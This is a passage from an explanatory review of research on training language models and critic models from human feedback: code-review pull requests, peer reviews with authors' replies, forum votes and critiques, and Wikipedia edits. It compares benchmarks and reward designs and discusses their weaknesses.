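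The researchers produced 41,700 training examples from about 200,000 pull requests. They first trained the models to imitate the generated comments, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for covering the items on the checklist. Both stages raised the models' scores on the Sphinx benchmark, which is scored out of 100.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After checklist rewards |
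|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.50 | 24.10 | 25.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 25.19 | 28.38 | 30.21 |

The checklist itself contributed less than one might infer from the table. When the researchers replaced it with an LLM judge's general opinion, the smaller model still scored 25.12. Removing the length penalty barely changed the checklist coverage score, which was 25.35, but it made the model's reviews so long that the length-adjusted share of their words matching the reference text fell from 11.52 to 3.25 percent.

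The largest gain was for GPT-4o, which went from 29.40 to 41.12 through imitation alone. GPT-4o also wrote the faulty code, the comments and the checklists, and judged the answers, so some of its improvement may come from learning the format and priorities of a test it helped create. The scoring also does little to penalise false alarms. Ninety percent of the score depends on how many of the known problems a review mentions, and extra complaints about the same code do not lower the score. The remaining 10 percent comes from recognising code that needs no comment.

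A good Sphinx score is better evidence of useful reviewing than a good BLEU score, because a critic has to raise specific points about the code to get one. But Sphinx still measures only the reviews, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether human or machine programmers write better code after reading them.

### Accepted changes and passing tests

A pull request also records the change that the project finally accepted, and a model can learn from that directly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests and kept 3.05 million, after removing those that bots had created, that projects had not merged, or that didn't touch the main source code. They converted each remaining change into search-and-replace instructions, which give a passage to find and the text to put in its place, and discarded any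 example that didn't reproduce the merged code exactly. Where a programmer had written only something like "Fixes #123", they added the text of the bug report.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 2 million of these pull requests. In a second stage, they trained it on 75,082 shorter exercises in finding the right file, finding the right part of it and writing the fix. Some exercises included irrelevant files that another model had wrongly selected, to teach the model to leave them unchanged.

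The researchers tested the trained model on SWE-bench, which gives a model a real problem report from GitHub and runs the project's tests on its solution. Compared with the standard instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the trained model solved 13.6 percentage points more of the 300 tasks in the Lite edition (about 41 tasks) and 12.3 points more of the 500 in the Verified edition (about 62). The researchers had excluded every SWE-bench project from their pull requests, so the model did not train on those projects at that stage.

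This result is good evidence that records of code review can improve a model's own code, but it doesn't show that the reviewers' comments caused the improvement. The pull requests averaged only about two comments each, and the gain combines the effects of accepted changes, bug reports and the second stage of training. If a comment led to the accepted version, the model benefits from the reviewer's judgement without having to interpret the comment.

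CTRL, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains a critic without any human critiques. The critic comments on a program, another model revises the program in response, and automatic tests check the revision. Training rewards the critic when the revised program passes, regardless of how the comment is worded. The resulting critics raised the share of programming problems solved after revision. Only the critic is trained, so this improvement comes from the two models working together.

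Rewards of this kind depend on tests, which cover only some of what reviewers care about. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Llama-3.1-70B classed 80 percent of CodeReviewer's comments as about refactoring (changes to code's structure that are meant to keep its behaviour the same) and 19 percent as about bugs. A program with confusing names or a badly placed class can pass every test. To train a critic to detect such problems, developers still need people's comments or a model's assessment of code quality.

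## Training experiments with peer reviews

Papers don't come with automatic tests, so experiments with peer reviews depend heavily on what reviewers wrote, both for training and for judging the results. The experiments below all train critic models and measure the quality of their reviews, but none tests whether learning from reviews makes a model better at doing research.

The simplest method is to train a model to reproduce reviews. OpenReviewer, a 2025 model with 8 billion parameters, reads a whole paper and writes a review of it. DeepReviewer, from the same year, also learned by imitation. Its training data covered about 13,000 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, according to *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its training examples include a written analysis that leads up to the review (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, *ReviewRL*, 2025).

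Models trained on peer reviews write fluently but, like careless reviewers, make many comments that would fit almost any paper. *ACTREVIEW* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked several systems for objections of one type, such as missing comparisons. The reference answers averaged 1.37 objections per request, while DeepReviewer produced 2.93 and OpenReviewer 3.71. OpenReviewer's objections rarely mentioned a section, table, technical abbreviation or number. Neither system was built for this task, so the test probably makes both look worse than they are.

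### Adding the authors' replies

Reviewers often name a problem without explaining how to fix it. Authors may supply the missing advice when they reply, by promising a particular experiment or a narrower claim. Ma and colleagues used these replies to build training data for a model called ActReview:

1. They collected the discussions of 20,010 papers from OpenReview, a site that publishes reviews under an open licence, and kept 15,819 papers with usable objections and replies.
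2. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, split each review into single objections. A language model then matched each objection to the part of the reply that answered it, which gave about 40,000 pairs.
3. GPT-5.4 rewrote each pair as a claim about what is wrong and suggestions about what to change, where, how and to what end. It had instructions to write as if the authors had not yet replied.
4. A search program added the passages of the paper that bear on the objection.

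One paper proposes making models harder to fool by using two training penalties, called SIR and AIR. The reviewer saw no clear reason to use both. The authors replied that the penalties act on different internal representations, and that experiments in the paper and an appendix showed AIR working with four existing methods. GPT-5.4 turned this exchange into three suggestions: test the penalties separately and together, explain their different roles, and test AIR with several existing methods. The first suggestion is useful and goes beyond the authors' reply. According to the authors, the paper already included the experiments in the third, though they may have added them after the review.

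Two annotators audited 500 rewritten examples and found 84.8 percent acceptable. The rewrite kept the reviewer's concern in 93.2 percent of cases, and the reply supported the suggestion in 86.4 percent. At that rate of acceptance, about 6,000 of the 40,000 examples would be unacceptable. The annotators checked whether each example was faithful to the review and the reply, and whether the suggested place for the change made sense, but not whether the reviewer was right.

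To measure the effect of rewriting, the team also trained the same model on raw reviews. For suggestions, BLEU was 34.1 with the rewritten data and 6.2 with the raw data. For claims, it was 11.1 and 10.8. The reference answers had also been rewritten, which gives the model trained on rewritten data an advantage in wording and layout, especially for suggestions. A measure of similarity in meaning rose from 42 to 48 for claims, so the benefit may extend a little beyond style. Overall, rewriting improved the scores much more for giving advice than for finding faults.

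### Checklists for single objections

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 90 percent of the examples and used the rest for reinforcement learning with GRPO. GPT-5.4 wrote a checklist for each remaining example after seeing the objection, the relevant passages and several of the model's own attempts. In one example, the paper described tests of a method on artificial shapes but included no measurements. Under its checklist, an answer earned credit for proposing an experiment that varied the shapes' curvature or sharp edges and named a measure of error, and lost credit for vaguely requesting broader evaluation. An answer that invented content or addressed the wrong type of objection scored zero.

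For how actionable its suggestions were, the model scored 65.2 before reinforcement learning, 77.6 after training with a separate checklist for each example, and 64.1 after training with a single checklist shared by all examples. GPT-5.4 wrote the checklists, supplied most of the rewards and gave these scores, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences.

Human evaluators are a better check. They compared ActReview with other systems on 200 requests without knowing which system wrote each answer. The table gives ActReview's win rate in percent, with a tie counted as half a win.

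| Opponent | Claims: technical accuracy | Claims: overall | Suggestions: technical accuracy | Suggestions: actionability | Suggestions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 49.6 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 56.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1 | 56.5 | 53.1 | 63.5 | 53.2 |
| OpenReviewer | 69.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| DeepReviewer | 76.2 | 72.8 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 71.9 |

With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is up to 7 points either way, so ActReview and GPT-5.1 were about equal on technical accuracy. Ma and colleagues describe this as a remaining gap, because the training that made ActReview's advice more concrete gave it no clear advantage in technical judgement. They also suspect that ActReview's fixed layout explains part of its lead over the commercial models, but when they made GPT-5.1 use a similar layout, ActReview's win rate against it on actionability rose to 59.7%.

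The same pattern appeared in a second test. People read 50 papers from 2025 and 2026, without seeing the reviews or replies, and identified 175 weaknesses. Annotators rated the models' comments from 0 to 2. ActReview and GPT-5.1, using the fixed layout, scored nearly the same on whether the weakness was real (1.68 and 1.67) and whether the comment was technically correct (1.66 and 1.64), but ActReview scored much higher on whether its advice would resolve the problem (1.70 against 1.23). This is stronger evidence than the first test because the people who identified the weaknesses had not read any author's reply. Still, 28 percent of ActReview's comments contained a technical error.

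### Objections with no basis in the paper

A model trained only on objections may learn to always find something to object to. ActReview's training examples all came from objections that reviewers had raised, although its instructions allowed it to answer "None". Ma and colleagues tested whether it would give that answer.

They paired papers with types of weakness that no reviewer had mentioned. Since reviewers leave out some flaws they notice, GPT-5.4 checked each paper and kept only the pairs for which it found no sign of the weakness. This left 360 unsupported objections, for which the right answer was "None". A person agreed with GPT-5.4 on 27 of 29 sampled pairs.

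| Model | Answered "None" to unsupported objections | Answered when a reviewer had raised the objection |
|---|---|---|
| ActReview | 78.3% | 95.4% |
| ActReview before reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.4% | 98.1% |
| DeepReviewer | 12.2% | 95.0% |

ActReview had most of its restraint before reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues suggest that this restraint comes from training examples that tie each claim to passages of the paper. The comparison has no figure for Qwen3-8B before any training, so it is hard to tell how much the examples contributed.

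An error rate of 21.7 percent is still high for a full review. Suppose that three of the 17 types of weakness on ActReview's list apply to a paper, and a user asks about all 17. At the rates in the table, ActReview would respond to about 2.9 of the real weaknesses (0.954 × 3) and give about 3.0 unfounded answers (0.217 × 14), so about half of its answers would be unfounded. GPT-5.1 would give 9.6 unfounded answers. The true figures could be worse, because the researchers preferred unsupported types that were unlike anything the reviewers had raised, and these may be easier to reject. The right-hand column also counts any answer as a success, even a mistaken one.

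### Are authors' replies a sound guide?

Authors write their replies to get a paper accepted, so they have reason to offer the easiest change that will satisfy the reviewer and to avoid admitting that a flaw is fatal. In the study by D'Arcy and colleagues, a reviewer questioned a paper's data split, and the authors only added a sentence calling it standard. A model trained on that reply would learn to recommend adding such a sentence.

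The selection of examples adds to this problem. For their benchmark, Ma and colleagues kept only objections that the authors had answered with a concrete action, and dropped cases where the reviewer remained unsatisfied. They acknowledge that this excludes flaws that no revision could repair and deep disagreements about novelty. The training data was similarly filtered for usable replies, so the model is rarely trained on a paper whose main idea doesn't work.

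A reply also shows one possible fix, and the model may present it as the only one. In the test with 175 weaknesses, ActReview wrongly presented a particular revision as necessary in 17.1 percent of its comments, compared with 5.7 percent for GPT-5.1. Reviewers who follow such advice could demand work that a paper doesn't need.

On the other hand, authors know their work better than anyone else and can tell which experiments are feasible. Their replies are also public, and a reviewer can reject a bad one. Ma and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the reply was incomplete and found that ActReview improved on it in 46 percent and chose a different solution in 20 percent. In one case, the authors had answered doubts about novelty by promising to clarify their introduction, a figure and the method section. ActReview instead recommended comparing the work with a standard method and testing what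 the new component contributed. The results are a little hard to interpret, because the researchers classed 28 percent of the answers as following a sufficient reply, though they had picked the cases because the replies were insufficient.

Replies therefore seem a reasonable source of advice about missing explanations, details and comparisons, but they are a poor guide to how serious an objection is or whether it was right.

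### The version that reviewers read

At ICLR, authors can revise a paper during the discussion. If a training example pairs the original review with the revised paper, the review may criticize a problem that the revision has already fixed. The model then learns to call an experiment missing when the paper includes it. The ActReview team's description of how it downloaded papers mentions no step for selecting the version that reviewers read.

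*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) matched each paper's first submission with its reviews and initial scores. It used 4,011 papers from ICLR 2025 for training and validation and 1,000 from ICLR 2026 for testing. Scores should also come from the same stage as the text. Su and colleagues left ratings out of their data because the available ratings usually reflect the reviewer's opinion after the discussion, while the text dates from before it.

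Fang and colleagues also changed how the model reads. Their 8-billion-parameter model, ProReviewer, goes through a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. For example, it may record a claim that a method works in many fields, then mark it as weak after finding that the experiments cover only one. The final review must cite log entries for each strength or weakness.

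A much larger model created examples of this process by reconstructing, from each paper and a human review of it, steps that could have led to the review. The steps had to cover every point in the review but could add others. ProReviewer was trained to imitate these steps, then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for valid steps, a complete review, scores close to those given by humans, and technical depth and use of evidence, as assessed by a judge.

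The log makes errors easier to trace. Two people checked 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews and found that the log supported 98.3 percent of them. But only 87.2 percent of the cited log entries were faithful to the paper. Errors in the rest often came from the model misreading a table. About one point in six either lacked support in the log or relied on an entry that was unfaithful to the paper.

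Fang and colleagues did not test version matching separately, but they did retrain DeepReviewer's method on the same matched data. The retrained model still missed nearly all the errors planted in test papers. Matching versions removes one source of false objections, but evidently it doesn't teach a model that imitates reviews to find errors.

### Other rewards for a reviewer

Several teams have changed what the model gets credit for. Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on DeepReviewer's data and then rewarded it for predicting the average human score. For a predicted score ŝ and an actual score s, the reward is

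exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The constant σ controls how quickly it falls.

This reward, combined with a penalty for missing sections, did not improve the text of the reviews. A judge model rated their analytical depth at 3.99 out of 5 before reinforcement learning and 3.96 after it. Depth rose to 4.18 only when the team added a second reward, for reviews that another judge model preferred to a reference review. A model can learn to predict scores without learning to explain them. When the model wasn't fine-tuned first, it didn't even learn to predict scores well. It gave most papers about a 6, which was a fairly safe answer because many papers in the training data had average scores between 5 and 6.

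*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) rewarded reviews for covering a list of aspects, such as criticism, praise and methods, and for agreeing with machine-written notes on the paper's figures and novelty. The reward for agreement is the share of relevant sentences consistent with the notes. A review can therefore get the full reward with a single sentence that repeats a note, while one that correctly disputes a note loses some of the reward. During training, criticism tended to fall as agreement with the novelty notes rose. The model had the highest total coverage score among the systems compared, but the researchers scored it with the same measures they had used to train it.

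### Later citations as a reward

All of these rewards come from people's or models' opinions of a paper or its review. Since two committees often disagree about the same paper, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, looked for a signal from outside the review process and chose later citations. They first fine-tuned a model on reviews and ratings of 16,861 papers, then rewarded it for ratings that matched citation counts. For a rating r and c citations, the reward is

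10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|,

plus 4 points if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7. Rating a paper 8 earns 10.4 points if it has 200 citations but only 2.8 if it has 20.

The researchers tested the model, ReviewGuard, on 2,365 papers that one venue had rejected and another had later published. The rank correlation between its ratings and the papers' citations was 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the 218 papers that first became public after June 2024, when the underlying model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.65. On those same papers, the correlation was 0.39 for human ratings and 0.60 for the model trained only on reviews. So the model had most of its advantage over human ratings before it was trained with the citation reward.

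Citations measure attention, which depends on a paper's topic, its authors' reputation and the size of its field as well as its quality. The reward uses raw counts, which also depend on a paper's age, so a sound paper from 2025 with only 5 citations by the end of that year has a target rating of 1. When the team adjusted the reward for field and year, the correlation with similarly adjusted citations rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.64.

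Another result suggests that the model hardly reviews the papers. Removing the body of a paper from the input changed the correlation by less than 0.04. The title and abstract may be enough to predict how much interest a paper will attract, but a reviewer can't check a proof or an experiment from them. The citation reward also didn't make the reviews more accurate. On 40 papers, ReviewGuard scored 3.84 for factual accuracy, and the model trained only on reviews scored 3.92.

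Rasool and colleagues raise many of these objections themselves. They recommend the score only as an optional signal for editors. They warn that using it to decide which papers deserve attention could make the prediction come true, since papers that few people see gather few citations.

### Resemblance and judgement

Su and colleagues relied most directly on resemblance to human reviews. They trained InternReviewer, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 72,000 examples and rewarded it when a scoring model found its review similar to the human one. InternReviewer could also search for related papers, and it lost points for citing anything it had not found. This second reward, which checks a fact, worked well. The average score rose from −0.82 to 0.86, on a scale where −1 means that a review cites something the model never retrieved.

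The effect of the similarity reward is harder to judge. The table compares similarity with how often people preferred a model's review to the human one.

| Model | Similarity to human reviews | Preferred to the human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 90% |
| InternReviewer | −0.91 | 85% |
| InternReviewer's base model, before this training | −2.36 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 45% |
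| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.26 | 25% |

Similarity to human reviewers distinguishes the weak systems from the strong ones but doesn't identify the best. GPT-5.2 resembled human reviewers less than InternReviewer did but won more often, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that its models surpass GPT-5 in human preference. The 5-point gain over the base model may also be noise. All the win rates are multiples of 5 percent, which is consistent with 20 comparisons per model. If that was the number, the gain is a single comparison.

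A more basic problem is that the similarity score treats the human review as perfect, which is odd if people prefer a model's review to it 85 percent of the time. Suppose a paper has four serious flaws and its reviewer found two. A model that finds the same two matches the reviewer completely, while a model that finds all four gets no credit for the extra two because they aren't in the human review. Similarity can show that a model has learned what reviews are like and is as good as a typical reviewer, but it can't show that the model is better.

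Planted errors offer a way around this, because the right answer doesn't depend on a reviewer. Fang and colleagues used 115 published papers, each in three altered versions with one logical error apiece, such as a conclusion that no longer follows from the result. They also measured how close each system's scores came to human ones on their ICLR 2026 papers, as

1 − |ŝ − s| / 9.

| System | Closeness to human scores | Planted errors found |
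|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer, another imitation method | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReviewer's method | 0.85 | 5% |
| AI-Scientist-v2, a prompted model with 397 billion parameters | 0.83 | 21% |
| ReviewRL's method | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | 0.88 | 27% |

The systems come almost equally close to human scores, but ProReviewer found more than five times as many errors as DeepReviewer's method. Closeness is also easy to achieve, since a model that gave every paper a 5 would score at least 0.89 for closeness on any paper with a human average between 4 and 6.

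Even the best system missed nearly three-quarters of the errors, some of which appeared in ProReviewer's log but not in its reviews. A language model judged whether each review had identified the error, and 12 percent of the detections in a human check were false. The test also doesn't penalize a system for raising extra objections that are wrong. The dataset includes the original version of every paper, so researchers could also run each system on the originals and count how often it raises the same objection when the error isn't there.

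## Training experiments with forum replies, votes and edits

The experiments with peer reviews used tens of thousands of examples. Forums provide millions of votes, but a vote shows only that a reader liked an answer, not why. Replies and edits contain more of the reason but need more sorting. Most of the studies below train models to judge text, and only a few also test whether a model's own writing improves.

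### Pretraining on votes

Human judgements of model outputs are expensive, so a model might first learn from public data what people tend to prefer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2021, tested this by adding a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language training and fine-tuning on a small set of judgements. The researchers collected about 8 million pairs for this stage.

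| Source | Training pairs | Which text counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section after an editor undid suspected vandalism |

For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, an answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with 100 and 110 upvotes therefore get the same score and form no pair, which removes many differences that are probably noise.

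After this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the models on seven unrelated tasks. One was to pick which summary of an article people had preferred. In another, HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five were ethics tests, such as deciding whether an action is morally acceptable. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on votes clearly raised average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller.

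Smaller models gained nothing, and the paper doesn't explain why. They may have learned little beyond trivial cues such as length. The researchers suspected that models had picked up such cues in a variant of the method that transferred poorly, in which the models learned only to compare texts and not also to predict the words of the better one.

### Good and bad labels instead of rankings

The researchers got better results when they stopped comparing the two texts with each other. If readers preferred answer A to answer B, they made two new comparisons, each about a single text:

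- A with the label "good" should score higher than A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" should score higher than B with the label "good".

Let s(x) be the score of text x when labelled "good" minus its score when labelled "bad". Under the usual loss for pairs, the two comparisons cost

log(1 + exp(−s(A))) + log(1 + exp(s(B))).

Training raises s for texts that won their comparison and lowers it for texts that lost. A text that wins half the time ends up near 0. The model learns to sort texts into two groups and doesn't have to rank them exactly.

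Averaged over the tasks, models pretrained on these labels were 5 percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on rankings when both were fine-tuned on 500 pairs, and 2 points more accurate with 5,000. The researchers attribute this to the model having to unlearn a detailed ranking when the next task ranks things differently.

The researchers tested this idea on 676 meaningless symbols in a random order. Some models first learned a version of the order scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and then had to learn the original. The more swaps, the more examples the models needed, and learning a badly scrambled order first was worse than no pretraining. Models that had learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as those that had learned a moderately scrambled order. Good/bad labels therefore discard detail that would help on a very similar task, but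 they do less harm on a different one.

### When a model writes the worse text

People had written both texts in all of these pairs. The researchers also trained a model with about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better Reddit comments, then replaced the worse comment in each pair with one the model wrote. Pretraining on these new pairs helped much more than the original pairs on HellaSwag and somewhat more on summaries, but results on the ethics tests were mixed.

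A simple explanation for this pattern is that the judge may have learned to recognise machine-written text, which helps only where such text tends to be worse. All the wrong answers in HellaSwag are machine-written, as are many of the summaries, whereas the ethics tests contain no machine-written text. However, pairs with machine-written text also expose the judge to mistakes that models make and people don't, which are missing from ordinary forum data.

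Developers still train models on pairs of human and model replies. *LLUMI* (2026) trains a model to write supportive replies to Reddit posts about mental health. Some of its 4,390 pairs for DPO compare the community's two highest-voted comments with a reply from an earlier version of the model. Training on these pairs could make the replies more supportive, or only make them less like the earlier model's.

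### Fifteen million votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, is the most direct successor to the 2021 experiment. It first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on five sets of tests. Guessing would score about 50 on a simple choice between two answers.

| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora |
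|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences of chat users | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Answers with known solutions | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench (chat, code, mathematics and safety) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

The choice of forum matters. Stack Exchange gave the best results throughout, perhaps because its voters can often check whether an answer works. Votes on mathematics alone were almost as useful as votes on everything, even for predicting what chat users like, so mathematicians' votes must reflect some qualities that people value elsewhere.

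The WorldPM team then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. Models of every size kept getting better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On tests with known solutions, such as mathematics and code, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of people's or AI judges' tastes, more votes brought no clear improvement. The team suggests that its models became less swayed by length and style, while some of the judges were still swayed by them. Another possible explanation is that votes on technical answers contain little information about taste.

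Most of the early findings therefore still hold. Forum votes transfer to other tasks, they help most when other data is scarce, and larger models benefit more from them. The advantage of good/bad labels remains untested at this scale. The paper says it follows the earlier preference for binary modelling, but its loss compares two answers directly, which the 2021 paper called ranked modelling.

The Qwen team also tested the effect on a model's own answers, which the 2021 paper did not. It fine-tuned WorldPM into a reward model and used that to train a chat model with GRPO. Scores on the company's in-house tests were 4 to 8 percent higher than when the reward model had not started from WorldPM. This is some of the best evidence that votes meant for people can improve a model's answers, although the models date from 2024 and stronger ones may improve less.

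### Votes on stories

Stories have no correct answer to check against. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained judges of fiction on votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit community where people write stories in response to a prompt. They filtered the pairs strictly:

- Both stories had at least 10 upvotes, and pairs with a difference of less than 25 percent were left out.
- The winner had been posted later, so it had collected more votes in less time.
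- Longer stories won only as often as shorter ones. Before this step, the longer story had won 65 percent of the time.

This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The rule about posting times corrects for how long readers could see a story, but not for herding, in which early votes attract more votes.

The best trained judge, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the voters on 78 percent of the test pairs, compared with 73 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model without special training. To check the filters, the team trained 1-billion-parameter judges on less strictly filtered data. A judge trained on 395,000 pairs without the posting-time rule reached 65 percent agreement. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but no balancing of length, reached 70 percent and chose the longer story in most cases. Both did worse than the judge trained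 on the much smaller filtered set. The test pairs had passed the same filters, which favours judges trained on filtered data, but a strong bias towards length is still a fault in a judge.

A trained judge's accuracy fell to 72 percent when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The judge had learned from reasoning written by GPT-4.1, and the voters may have had quite different reasons, or none they could have put into words.

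The judge was also much less reliable on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst. Readers preferred the story it picked as best 57 percent of the time and the one it picked as worst 41 percent of the time. This was better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did no better than chance, but still weak given that the stories compared were the judge's top and bottom picks out of 64. Fein and colleagues conclude that judges of fiction need richer training signals, such as feedback based on specific criteria.

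### Votes as a reward

A judge model's mistakes matter more when another model is trained to score well with it. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) built a reward model from 400,000 Reddit comments. They counted a comment as a success if its score was at least 40 percent of that of the comment it replied to. The reward model predicted success correctly 71 percent of the time. They then used it in reinforcement learning to train six language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, once with ordinary chat prompts and once with Reddit conversations.

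All six models got slightly better at recognising humour in both versions. Their scores rose from between 0.49 and 0.51 to between 0.50 and 0.54, on a test where guessing scores 0.5 because the two answers are equally common. But the models became less factual in every condition, even when they had trained on ordinary chat prompts and seen no Reddit text. The votes themselves therefore seem to be the cause, since a reader can upvote a funny or confident comment without checking whether it is true.

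A second result casts doubt on choosing a reward model by its accuracy. When Scott and Roberts added details such as the community and the time of posting, the reward model predicted votes better, but the models it trained were worse. These details affect votes, but changing the time of posting doesn't make a chatbot's answer any better.

The models were small and mostly old, so larger ones may not lose factuality in the same way. The loss may also be specific to Reddit, because training on Stack Exchange votes made the WorldPM models better at detecting factual errors.

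### Learning to critique from forum replies

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for explanations of what is wrong with an answer in the replies to it. They collected questions from Stack Exchange and 16 of the more serious Reddit communities, each with an answer and a reply that criticised the answer.

Most replies aren't critiques, so the team kept those with phrases such as "you're right" for a mostly sound answer and "incorrect" or "disagree" for a faulty one. It also kept replies that came before an edit to the answer. A reply that called an answer wrong also needed a score above 2 and more votes than the answer. The team kept only one reply per post. It also removed any example with a web link, which probably excluded some replies that cited evidence.

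The team also paid a contractor for 1,317 critiques, mostly of answers by language models. At the quoted price of $8 each, these cost about $10,500. The annotators could see the correct answer next to the faulty one. The full training set had about 8,000 examples, so roughly five-sixths came from forums.

One forum example shows the kind of critique that passed the filters. Someone asked whether Internet Explorer would ever support a setting for rounded corners. The answer said that version 8 would not, and that Microsoft had announced nothing beyond version 8, which was rumoured to be the last for Windows XP. The critique begins "You are obviously wrong, because IE9 is supposed to support CSS3 too". Its writer adds that the browser isn't dying, but that they wish somebody would kill it.

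The reply gives useful news about version 9, but it is a poor example of criticism. The answer never said that version 9 would lack the feature or that the browser was dying. It said only that there was no announcement about the feature, which may well have been true when its author wrote it. A model trained on this example learns to call an outdated answer "obviously wrong" and to argue against claims nobody made. By contrast, a paid annotator who reviewed a recipe for homemade clay pointed out the wrong ingredient, named the right one and guessed how the mistake had happened.

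The trained model, Shepherd, has 7 billion parameters. Human raters compared its critiques with ChatGPT's on 352 answers, and Shepherd's won 49.6 percent of the time across all the test sets. Its critiques received the top rating more often than ChatGPT's, but it also misjudged more often whether an answer was correct. A critic with that weakness is risky as a source of rewards, since a detailed explanation of a nonexistent mistake can still be persuasive.

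Shepherd did best on material similar to its training data. On 52 newer Reddit questions with answers written by forum users, it beat ChatGPT 66 percent of the time. On the other six test sets, where it critiqued model outputs, it won an average of 47 percent of the time. The Reddit figure has a margin of error of about 13 points because there were so few questions, but the gap is what one would expect if a critic learns mainly about the mistakes people make.

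Adding more of the paid critiques improved Shepherd's results, according to GPT-4's ratings. Every version in that comparison was trained on all of the forum data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the forum replies helped. The Shepherd paper calls the forum data more informative and diverse than the paid data, but that judgement comes from reading the examples.

### Imitating critiques or turning them into checklists

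A more recent study suggests that imitation was the wrong use for such critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had 12,000 purpose-written critiques of model answers and 48,000 preference pairs without critiques, some of them from LitBench. They used the critiques to train a second model to list the points that a good critique of a given answer should cover. During training, a checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's own critique, and the judge earns extra reward of

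2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique that gets two points right, misses one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. The extra reward counts only if the judge also picks the better answer.

The LitBench test set shows how the methods compare on stories.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% |
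| Imitating the critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Rewarding correct choices only (GRPO) | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| DPO on preferences | 64.3% | 69.3% |
| Rewarding correct choices and covered points (EnGRICH) | 65.7% | 69.6% |

Training the models to imitate the critics made both worse at judging fiction. Imitation didn't hurt on every kind of text, since it raised the larger model's average over seven benchmarks from 63.1 to 65.2 percent, though it lowered the smaller model's from 62.9 to 61.4. The fairest comparison for EnGRICH is with rewarding correct choices only, because that method could also learn from the LitBench pairs. In that comparison, the checklists added between 2 and 3 points on stories. On the larger model, DPO came within half a point of EnGRICH, so preferences alone could provide much of the gain.

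EnGRICH also used the Gemma judge to train another model. That model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, rose from 84.8 to 87.1 percent. When the judge had learned only from correct choices, the score fell to 83.7 percent instead. So critiques can improve a model's answers by training the judge that rewards them. However, these critiques were about model answers and written for training, and nobody has run the same test with forum replies.

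### Wikipedia edits as instructions

An edit shows the improved text, and the editor's comment may hint at what needed changing. In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 5 million Wikipedia edits. Given the old passage and up to three background documents, the model learned to produce the editor's comment, as a plan, and then the new passage. The team excluded edits by bots and edits that somebody later reversed.

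Unlike most of the experiments here, this one measures a model's own work. Given the real editor's comment, PEER reproduced 26 percent of the changes in a set of Wikipedia edits. A version trained and run without comments reproduced 20 percent. The skill carried over to other sites, with 21 percent reproduced with the comment and 11 percent without it on the news site Wikinews, and 11 and 4.5 percent on Stack Exchange's cooking forum. The figures are low partly because the test is strict, since there are many good ways to edit a passage. They also suggest that PEER was better at carrying out a request than at noticing what a text needed.

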